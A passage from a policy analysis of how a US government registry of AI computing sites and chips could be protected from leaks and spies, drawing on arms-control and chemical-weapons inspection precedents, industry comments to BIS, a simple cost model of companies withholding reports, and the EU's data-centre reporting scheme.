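Classifying the registry would limit it to vetted readers, bring heavier penalties and put it on networks that trained staff already run. The penalties probably discourage insiders more than spies, who work for another government and may never enter the United States, but they don't discourage every insider. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence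 analyst, had copied hundreds of thousands of documents from a classified network that a very large number of people could access. A registry with a few dozen approved readers would have fewer potential leakers, though any of them could copy all 50 kilobytes of it onto almost any storage device and carry it out.

The network also protects the file only if users keep their login credentials secure. Three BIS employees had saved credentials for a classified system on an unclassified network. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General adds that BIS was not searching users' files for classified material, although another executive order required it to assess its own compliance.

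Classifying the registry would make it harder to use. An analyst who wanted to compare it with customs records would have to bring those records onto the classified network and get any findings reviewed before sending them to an inspector without a clearance. New analysts would have to wait for vetting, which often takes months. Most state officials who plan for power cuts would be unable to read the registry. Staff at AI companies would have the same problem, although some may need clearances anyway. An executive order of June 2026 provides for classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

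Sharing with other governments matters most for catching smugglers, since the chips they divert usually pass through a third country. Under Obama's order, BIS could consent to giving its own classified records to a foreign government. It would then have to rely on that government to protect them, and customs officers at a busy port are unlikely to have a network suitable for classified records. If those officers can't read the list of missing serial numbers, they will catch few smugglers with it, which is a good reason to keep the chip file separate and unclassified even if officials classify the file on sites.

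Even if the registry as a whole were classified, the custodian could tell Operator A that its own row had been stolen, as long as each row were unclassified by itself. The order also allows emergency disclosure to people without clearances when there is an imminent threat to life or when defending the country requires it. That would cover a planned drone strike but might not cover a planned theft of model weights, so the registry law should require a warning in that case too.

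Outside auditors would keep some access to a classified registry. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, can inspect how agencies handle classified records, and inspectors general and congressional auditors have cleared staff. But the public would learn less from them. People know about BIS's failures in detail because the inspector general could publish most of what the testers found. Independent researchers without clearances could no longer test draft releases for the mosaic effect. If someone sued for the registry, the government would claim it was exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption covers records that "are in fact properly classified", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*. Judges can test that claim but usually defer to the agency.

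Whether these drawbacks are justified depends on what the registry contains. A file describing the planned runs and security measures of 15 companies would be dangerous enough to classify as Secret. If the government collected only the reduced rows proposed earlier, CUI rules and an isolated computer would give most of the protection of a Secret classification and let far more people use the data.

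### Inspectors inside chemical plants and nuclear sites

International inspectors have held sensitive industrial data for decades. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, states declare plants that make or use certain chemicals above set quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) receives the declarations and inspects the plants. American companies submit their declarations to BIS, the proposed custodian of a compute registry, so BIS already runs a register of industrial sites for a treaty.

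The Chemical Weapons Convention has an annex on confidentiality. Inspectors may ask only for the information they need, and the OPCW's staff see only what their work requires. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. For some chemicals, plants report production in wide bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, and a compute registry could use size bands in much the same way. During the most intrusive inspections, a plant may cover equipment and log off computers unrelated to chemical weapons.

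These rules leave companies with some risk. The OPCW is not liable if an employee leaks a trade secret. Member states also receive one another's declarations, so a rival government may have a plant's data without stealing it. The OPCW is also a target for spies. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four members of Russian military intelligence beside its headquarters with equipment for breaking into its wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, and that work is a more likely motive than industrial secrets.

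The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a stricter option for the most sensitive designs. Under its standard safeguards agreement, drawn up in the early 1970s, a state can ask inspectors to examine such a design on the state's premises. The agency takes no copy, as long as the design stays available for further examination. An inspector could read Operator A's security plan at Quarry Road on the same terms.

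Iran's case shows that suspicion can damage such a system even when the inspectors' data adds little to what attackers already know. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. Iranian officials accused the agency of helping the attackers, and Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation. The main sites had been public knowledge for years, so the attackers did not need IAEA files to find them. A state that had declared its data centres and then lost one to a missile would probably react in the same way, whether or not the attackers had used its declarations.

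### What Russia and the United States told each other

Rivals have also told each other where their weapons are. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. Twice a year the two governments exchanged databases listing the types, numbers and bases of their long-range missiles, launchers and heavy bombers. Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, and each side notified the other when it moved one between bases. By early 2023 the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

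Inspectors checked the database by sampling. At a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads were on each deployed missile, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. Covers hid the warheads' shape, so the inspectors could confirm the number without learning the design. The exchange left out where submarines were on patrol. The public saw much less than the two governments, mainly overall totals and whatever each side released about its own forces.

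In return, each side could plan against a known force instead of the largest one it could imagine. American satellites could already photograph missile silos, but they could not read a missile's identifier or count the warheads under its nose cone. The exchange therefore added most where other sources were weakest, and the value of a stolen registry likewise depends on how much it adds to what the thief can learn from other sources.

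The data exchange under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, ended as relations between the two countries collapsed. Both sides stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, and the United States soon stopped sharing its own data. American officials then reported that they could not confirm whether Russia was keeping to the warhead limit. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, and neither government could take back the information it had already given the other about its bases.

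Disclosing locations under New START mattered less for missiles than it would for data centres. Neither country could safely attack the bases on the list, because submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. AI companies have no hidden reserve of this kind. Destroying the ten largest sites in the invented country would eliminate up to a fifth of its chips, and replacing them would take months or years. New START is good evidence that rivals will exchange the locations of weapons when enough of them would survive an attack, but weaker evidence that they would do the same for large, fragile buildings.

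### The dams inventory reopens

The Army Corps of Engineers restricted access to its dams inventory after the attacks of September 2001, fearing that terrorists would use it. When an unauthorised person gained access in 2013, the restricted information included each dam's downstream hazard rating. By 2022 the Corps had published this rating for most dams on the inventory's website, often with the latest assessment of the dam's condition. It also published maps for many of its own dams, showing the land that would flood if they failed. Some federal agencies continued to withhold the condition of dams they owned.

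The Corps released the information for the safety of people who live below dams. Residents can't plan an escape route or press a dam's owner to make repairs unless they know they are at risk. A dam is far more likely to fail from age or heavy rain than from sabotage, and an attacker with a terrain map can roughly work out where the water would go.

This reasoning supports publishing some fields of a compute registry. Quarry Road's neighbours can use its power and water figures, because the site affects their bills and supplies, and attackers can already estimate its power use from the cooling equipment. But publishing when a training run starts or who maintains the servers would make few neighbours safer, and would help an attacker much more than the public.

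### Would openness steady a rivalry?

The best argument for showing the registry to a rival is that governments build too much when they don't know what the other side has. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful and the United States was ahead, but Washington had already started a large expansion. A government guessing at a rival's computing power could make the same mistake. If Epoch AI's central estimate for Horinger is right, a cautious planner who assumed the top of its range would overestimate the site by 74 per cent.

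That error alone would hardly start a race, because Horinger would still be far smaller than the largest American site. Accurate information can also raise tensions. In October 1961, American officials announced that they knew how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and some historians think exposing this weakness helped persuade Moscow to put missiles in Cuba a year later. A government that learned from a registry that it was much further behind in AI than it had thought might decide to steal more, or to attack before the gap grew. Chip counts also show only what a country could do, so two governments could agree on the numbers and still distrust each other about what the chips were training.

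However, governments need not share everything in an exchange. Under New START, the United States and Russia shared the locations of their bases and their weapons totals, but not the positions of their submarines. A compute registry's fields can similarly be divided into those to share and those to withhold.

| Field | Secrecy at home | Exchange with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and addresses of large sites | Unclassified | Share |
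| Addresses of small sites | CUI | Seal, and open for an inspection |
| Chip counts | CUI for one site, Secret for the full list | Share in size bands |
| Planned runs | Secret until the run ends | Share afterwards |
| Security measures | Leave at the site | Withhold |

Data shared in this form would give a strong state little information about large sites that it could not get from satellites, so sharing it would add little to the risk of attack. The two governments should still keep the exchange confidential, because a weaker attacker, such as an armed group with no satellites, would learn more from it, and neither government could be sure that the other would protect the file.

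China would probably object that a registry could expose smuggling. A truthful declaration of every chip in the country would include those that arrived in breach of American export controls, and identifiers would help BIS find the sellers. If China left those chips out, American intelligence might find an undeclared site and conclude that the whole declaration was false. The two governments would probably have to agree first on an amnesty for chips already in China, or count computing power without identifiers and lose the ability to trace individual chips.

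## How fear of breaches affects company reporting

Operators supply most of the information in a registry, and an operator that expects the custodian to leak its report has a reason to send a vague one or none at all. Companies raised this worry when BIS asked for comments on its proposed reporting rule in 2024. The three large trade groups that raised it asked for changes to the rule, but none asked BIS to drop the reporting requirement.

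### What companies told BIS

In *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA asked BIS to describe in the rule how it would secure the reports, to collect no more than it needed, and to offer a safer channel than email. Publishing a full account of the defences would help attackers, which is also why Villasenor did not want operators' precautions on file. BIS could instead name the security standard its system had to meet and publish an outside tester's judgement of whether it did.

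SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, made the most specific requests. It wanted BIS to keep the reports in an isolated environment, control who could read them, and limit copying them out. It also criticised encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email, since anyone who can read the mailbox gets both. It suggested the website where software suppliers file security declarations with CISA as a possible model. Nine months earlier, an intruder had reached a different CISA system, the chemical security database.

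The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) dealt with security in one short passage near the end of its letter, asking BIS to keep the reports confidential, store them securely and exempt them from information requests.

All three groups wrote more about paperwork than about hacking. BIS's estimate of the paperwork works out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, and all three groups thought that was too low. The Chamber wanted annual reports instead of quarterly ones, and the other two would have accepted reports every six months.

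Two nonprofits worried about the dangers of advanced AI wanted BIS to collect more information. The Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024) called for a registry of large American clusters that would list individual chips. Chip-makers would report large purchases, and employees of AI companies could report risks to BIS in confidence.

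MIRI (2024) argued that the sensitivity of the data did not excuse insufficient reporting. It proposed three tiers of secrecy, with cybersecurity measures and the locations of model weights in the highest. But it also wanted BIS to ask which staff had access to the hardware and to request details of people who had recently left after working with sensitive information. A foreign intelligence service looking for recruits would value this list much as it valued OPM's files. A secrecy tier only limits which officials may read the list.

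Like the trade groups, MIRI warned that leaks from BIS would be "a large security liability to the data centers". MIRI had no interest in weakening the rule, so its warning is better evidence that the danger is real than anything the trade groups wrote.

### Telling fear from dislike of regulation

Several of the trade groups' requests would help a company whether it feared hackers or just wanted less work, so the risk of a breach can be both real and a convenient argument. Annual reports, for example, mean less paperwork and fewer messages for a spy to intercept. SIIA asked BIS to collect as little as possible, but it also wanted companies to be allowed longer, more open-ended answers about their safety practices, which would add to the information BIS holds.

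For some critics, the breach argument was secondary. CTA (2024), a consumer technology trade group, warned of "a new target for foreign hackers" in half a sentence of a letter that mostly argued against over-regulation. The letter addressed a separate proposal that would have made cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* did not mention breaches. The centre, part of a Washington think tank, objected to using computing power to determine which models were risky, though it saw value in the government collecting data on the industry.

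A company can easily say in a letter that it fears a breach, so its actions are better evidence of whether it does. A government could test this by offering a safer but more laborious way to report, such as hand-delivering an encrypted disc every quarter. A company that feared theft should accept, while one that wanted less work would object even more.

AI companies voluntarily announce the locations and power of their largest sites when they want investors or customers to notice, but they don't announce the names of maintenance contractors or the dates of future training runs. Fear of a breach is therefore a believable reason to withhold those names and dates from a registry, but not to withhold the power of a site that the company has already advertised.

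The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposes the Chip Security Act because it thinks the bill's location checks would make chips less secure. In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, also called back doors and kill switches in chips a gift to hackers. Yet Nvidia itself now plans to require foreign firms that rent out its chips to run location-checking software.

The two positions are compatible, since software that reports a chip's location is less dangerous than a circuit that lets someone switch the chip off remotely. But Nvidia can hardly argue now that a central record of chip locations is too dangerous to exist, though it could still say that it trusts its own security more than the government's, which is reasonable given how BIS performed in its inspector general's test.

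### When it pays to withhold

A simple model shows when a company would gain by withholding a report. Let q be the chance that the custodian leaks the report in a given year, L the company's extra loss if it leaks, and C the cost of preparing it. Let p be the chance that the government catches and punishes a company that withholds, and F the penalty. If only money matters to the company, it withholds when qL + C is greater than pF.

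Suppose Operator A expects a 5 per cent chance each year of a leak that would cost it $50 million. Its expected loss is $2.5 million a year. If the report takes 333 hours at $150 an hour, it adds about $50,000. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, anyone who wilfully fails to supply required information faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. If the chance of punishment is 50 per cent, the expected fine is at most $5,000, compared with an expected cost of $2.55 million for reporting.

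Operator A would save money by not reporting even if it did not fear a leak, because the paperwork alone costs ten times the expected fine. Widespread failure to report under such a law would therefore not show that companies feared a breach.

Fear of a breach would affect whether companies report if the fine were somewhat higher. A general federal sentencing law allows fines of up to $200,000 for organisations convicted of offences of this class, unless the law creating the offence rules that out. With a $200,000 fine, the expected fine would be $100,000. A company that did not fear a leak would then report, but one that expected a leak to cost it more than $1 million would not.

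Real companies that don't report risk more than the fine. An executive could go to prison for a year, and many of these companies need export licences from BIS. Operator A would report only if everything it could lose by withholding were worth at least $5.1 million, which is plausible for a company that sells or uses advanced chips abroad. That may be why AI companies answered the January 2024 survey despite the small fine.

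The model also applies to individual fields, and BIS should expect good answers about hardware and poor ones about security. An operator is probably more likely to give a vague answer than to refuse outright. Operator A has little reason to falsify the chip count at Quarry Road, because an inspector can check it and a leak of that figure would do limited harm. A leaked description of the site's security would do more harm, and an official in Washington reading a vague one could not easily tell what was missing, let alone prove that the operator had been vague on purpose.

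### The EU's reporting scheme

The best evidence on how data centre operators respond to a reporting law comes from Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers every data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, equivalent to about 250 of the hypothetical Model X chips. Operators had to file by 15 September 2024 and must now file by 15 May each year. They report energy and water use, floor area and the owner's name, but give the location only as a local government area.

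For the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), consultants counted 770 first-round reports against an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35 per cent. Schmidt and Joyner put the share of eligible data centres that reported at 36 per cent, but nobody knows how many were eligible. The estimate of 2,199 includes an unknown number of sites below the reporting threshold, and only 608 of the reports came from sites known to be above it. Counting only those 608, the response rate was about 55 per cent if half of the 2,199 sites were above the threshold, and about 28 per cent if all of them were.

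The rate varied enormously between countries:

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% |

The same EU confidentiality rule applied in all five countries, and many of the same companies operate in several of them. Fear of a breach is unlikely to differ that much between Germany and Sweden, so most of the variation probably comes from how national governments ran the scheme. Germany and the Netherlands sent their data late, and Ireland had trouble setting up a system to collect it.

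The consultants' other explanations were also mostly practical. Some operators did not measure what the law required, and others had technical trouble with a new website. At a workshop, 75 per cent of participants rated the reporting difficult or fairly difficult. One explanation involved secrecy. Companies that rent out space in their buildings often lack data on their clients' machines, or have signed contracts that forbid sharing it. The consultants did not list fear of hackers, but the user survey analysed only the answers of people who had taken part in the scheme, so it could not show why others had not.

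Submitted reports can also be unusable. The consultants judged that about 77 per cent of the participating data centres had given consistent figures. Some of the rest had probably confused their units. Estonia sent ranges instead of exact numbers for three data centres, so the consultants had to leave them out.

### Secrecy from rivals and secrecy from spies

The scheme's confidentiality clause for individual data centres is almost identical to wording that Microsoft and a lobby group proposed. The Commission says confidentiality was always part of its plan, but sources told Schmidt and Joyner that officials also feared operators would stop reporting if the figures became public.

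The first round neither confirms nor refutes that fear. Many operators did not report even though the law promised secrecy, but the response might have been worse without that promise. Comparing a round with the secrecy clause to one without it would provide better evidence. That may never be possible, because a version of the new rules described by the law firm Philip Lee keeps the clause for everything except what appears on a public label.

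Those labels will provide a weaker test. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that the first labels for individual data centres should appear in 2027. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) explains that they will grade energy and water efficiency from A to G. If only inefficient sites stop reporting, the likely reason is embarrassment, because an attacker could learn almost nothing about a site's size from its efficiency grade.

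In Europe, companies have mostly raised concerns about competitors. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), the lobby group behind the clause, opposes publishing a site's total energy use because rivals could work out its computing capacity and learn about its customers. The claim about capacity is sound, as dividing the power at Quarry Road by the power per chip shows. But the group was objecting to lawful publication. A company worried about that might willingly report to a government that kept its figures private, while one that feared hackers would still hesitate.

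### What happened when American law protected reports

An FBI operation against the Hive ransomware gang provided a rare direct measurement of underreporting. For about seven months from July 2022, the FBI had secret access to the gang's network and could see who the victims were. FBI director Christopher Wray said in January 2023 that only about 20 per cent of them had reported to law enforcement. Unlike the European figure, this one is based on a reliable count of victims, but it doesn't explain why the others didn't report. In surveys that the Computer Security Institute ran with the FBI in the mid-2000s, companies commonly cited bad publicity and the fear that competitors would benefit as reasons for not reporting attacks.

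Congress tried to remove some of these obstacles in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act protects companies from lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack, such as a hostile internet address, and exempts what they share from public records requests. The Department of Homeland Security set up an automated service to exchange the data. In 2024, the department's inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from about 300 in 2020 to 135 in 2022 and that the volume of shared data had dropped by more than 90 per cent, although the protections had not changed.

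The inspector general attributed part of the fall to a large contributor that had stopped sharing because of security concerns about moving its data into the service. This is the clearest case of security fears reducing information sharing, but the contributor was a federal agency, and it never specified its concerns. The case also shows the limits of legal protection, which addresses lawsuits and publicity but does not prevent theft.

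A before-and-after comparison may still be possible, because the 2015 protections lapsed for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Counting what companies shared before, during and after the lapse would help isolate the effect of the protections. A 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours and restricts how regulators may use the reports. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the rule that would bring this requirement into force, so there is not yet a long record of reports to study.

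### What would make reporting worthwhile

Each remedy changes a different part of the model. For each one, the table shows the total penalty above which Operator A would gain by reporting. The effects assigned to the remedies are invented.

| Remedy | Assumed effect | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% chance of a leak; 50% chance of punishment | $5.1 million |
| Prompt warning of a breach | Cuts the expected loss by 30% | $3.6 million |
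| Purchase records as a cross-check | Raises the chance of punishment to 95% | $2.7 million |
| Government pays half the loss | Halves the expected loss | $2.6 million |
| Security test before collection | Cuts the chance of a leak to 1% | $1.1 million |
| Security test and purchase records | Both effects together | $0.6 million |

A duty to warn operators would take little work to carry out, since there are only 15 to telephone. Warnings would prevent 30 per cent of the loss from leaks if the custodian noticed half of all leaks in time and a warned operator could avoid 60 per cent of the loss by changing contractors or moving a training run. The law should require a warning within days, because CISA took 146 days to write to the chemical companies.

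Compensation is harder to arrange. Liability protection like that in the 2015 act would stop others from suing Operator A over what it reported, but would not repay Operator A for a theft from BIS. OPM's victims got a $63 million settlement in 2022, seven years after the breach became public, but only people who could show a financial loss were eligible. Operator A would have to prove that the thieves had learned about Quarry Road from the registry and not from Operator A's own network. A fixed payment for each leaked row would remove the need for that proof and give the custodian's department a financial reason to protect the file.

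The Future of Life Institute recommended purchase records, which would make it harder for companies to hide hardware. BIS would also have to protect the sellers' reports, since they would show who owns the chips. These records would not reveal a missing training plan or a vague description of security, but the institute's proposed channel for employees might, since some employees would know what their company had left out.

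An independent security test has the largest effect in the model, and it should come before any company has to report. The testers could begin with SIIA's list, checking that the system is isolated and that nobody can copy the file out unnoticed. They would have to repeat the test regularly, because BIS has let working protections lapse before. Testing first would delay reporting, perhaps by a year or more, and during that time the government would know less about who could train a dangerous model. Meanwhile, it could collect only the least sensitive fields, such as chip counts at well-known sites. A pass would also help show whether companies' objections were sincere, since a company that had asked only for better security would have little reason to keep objecting.
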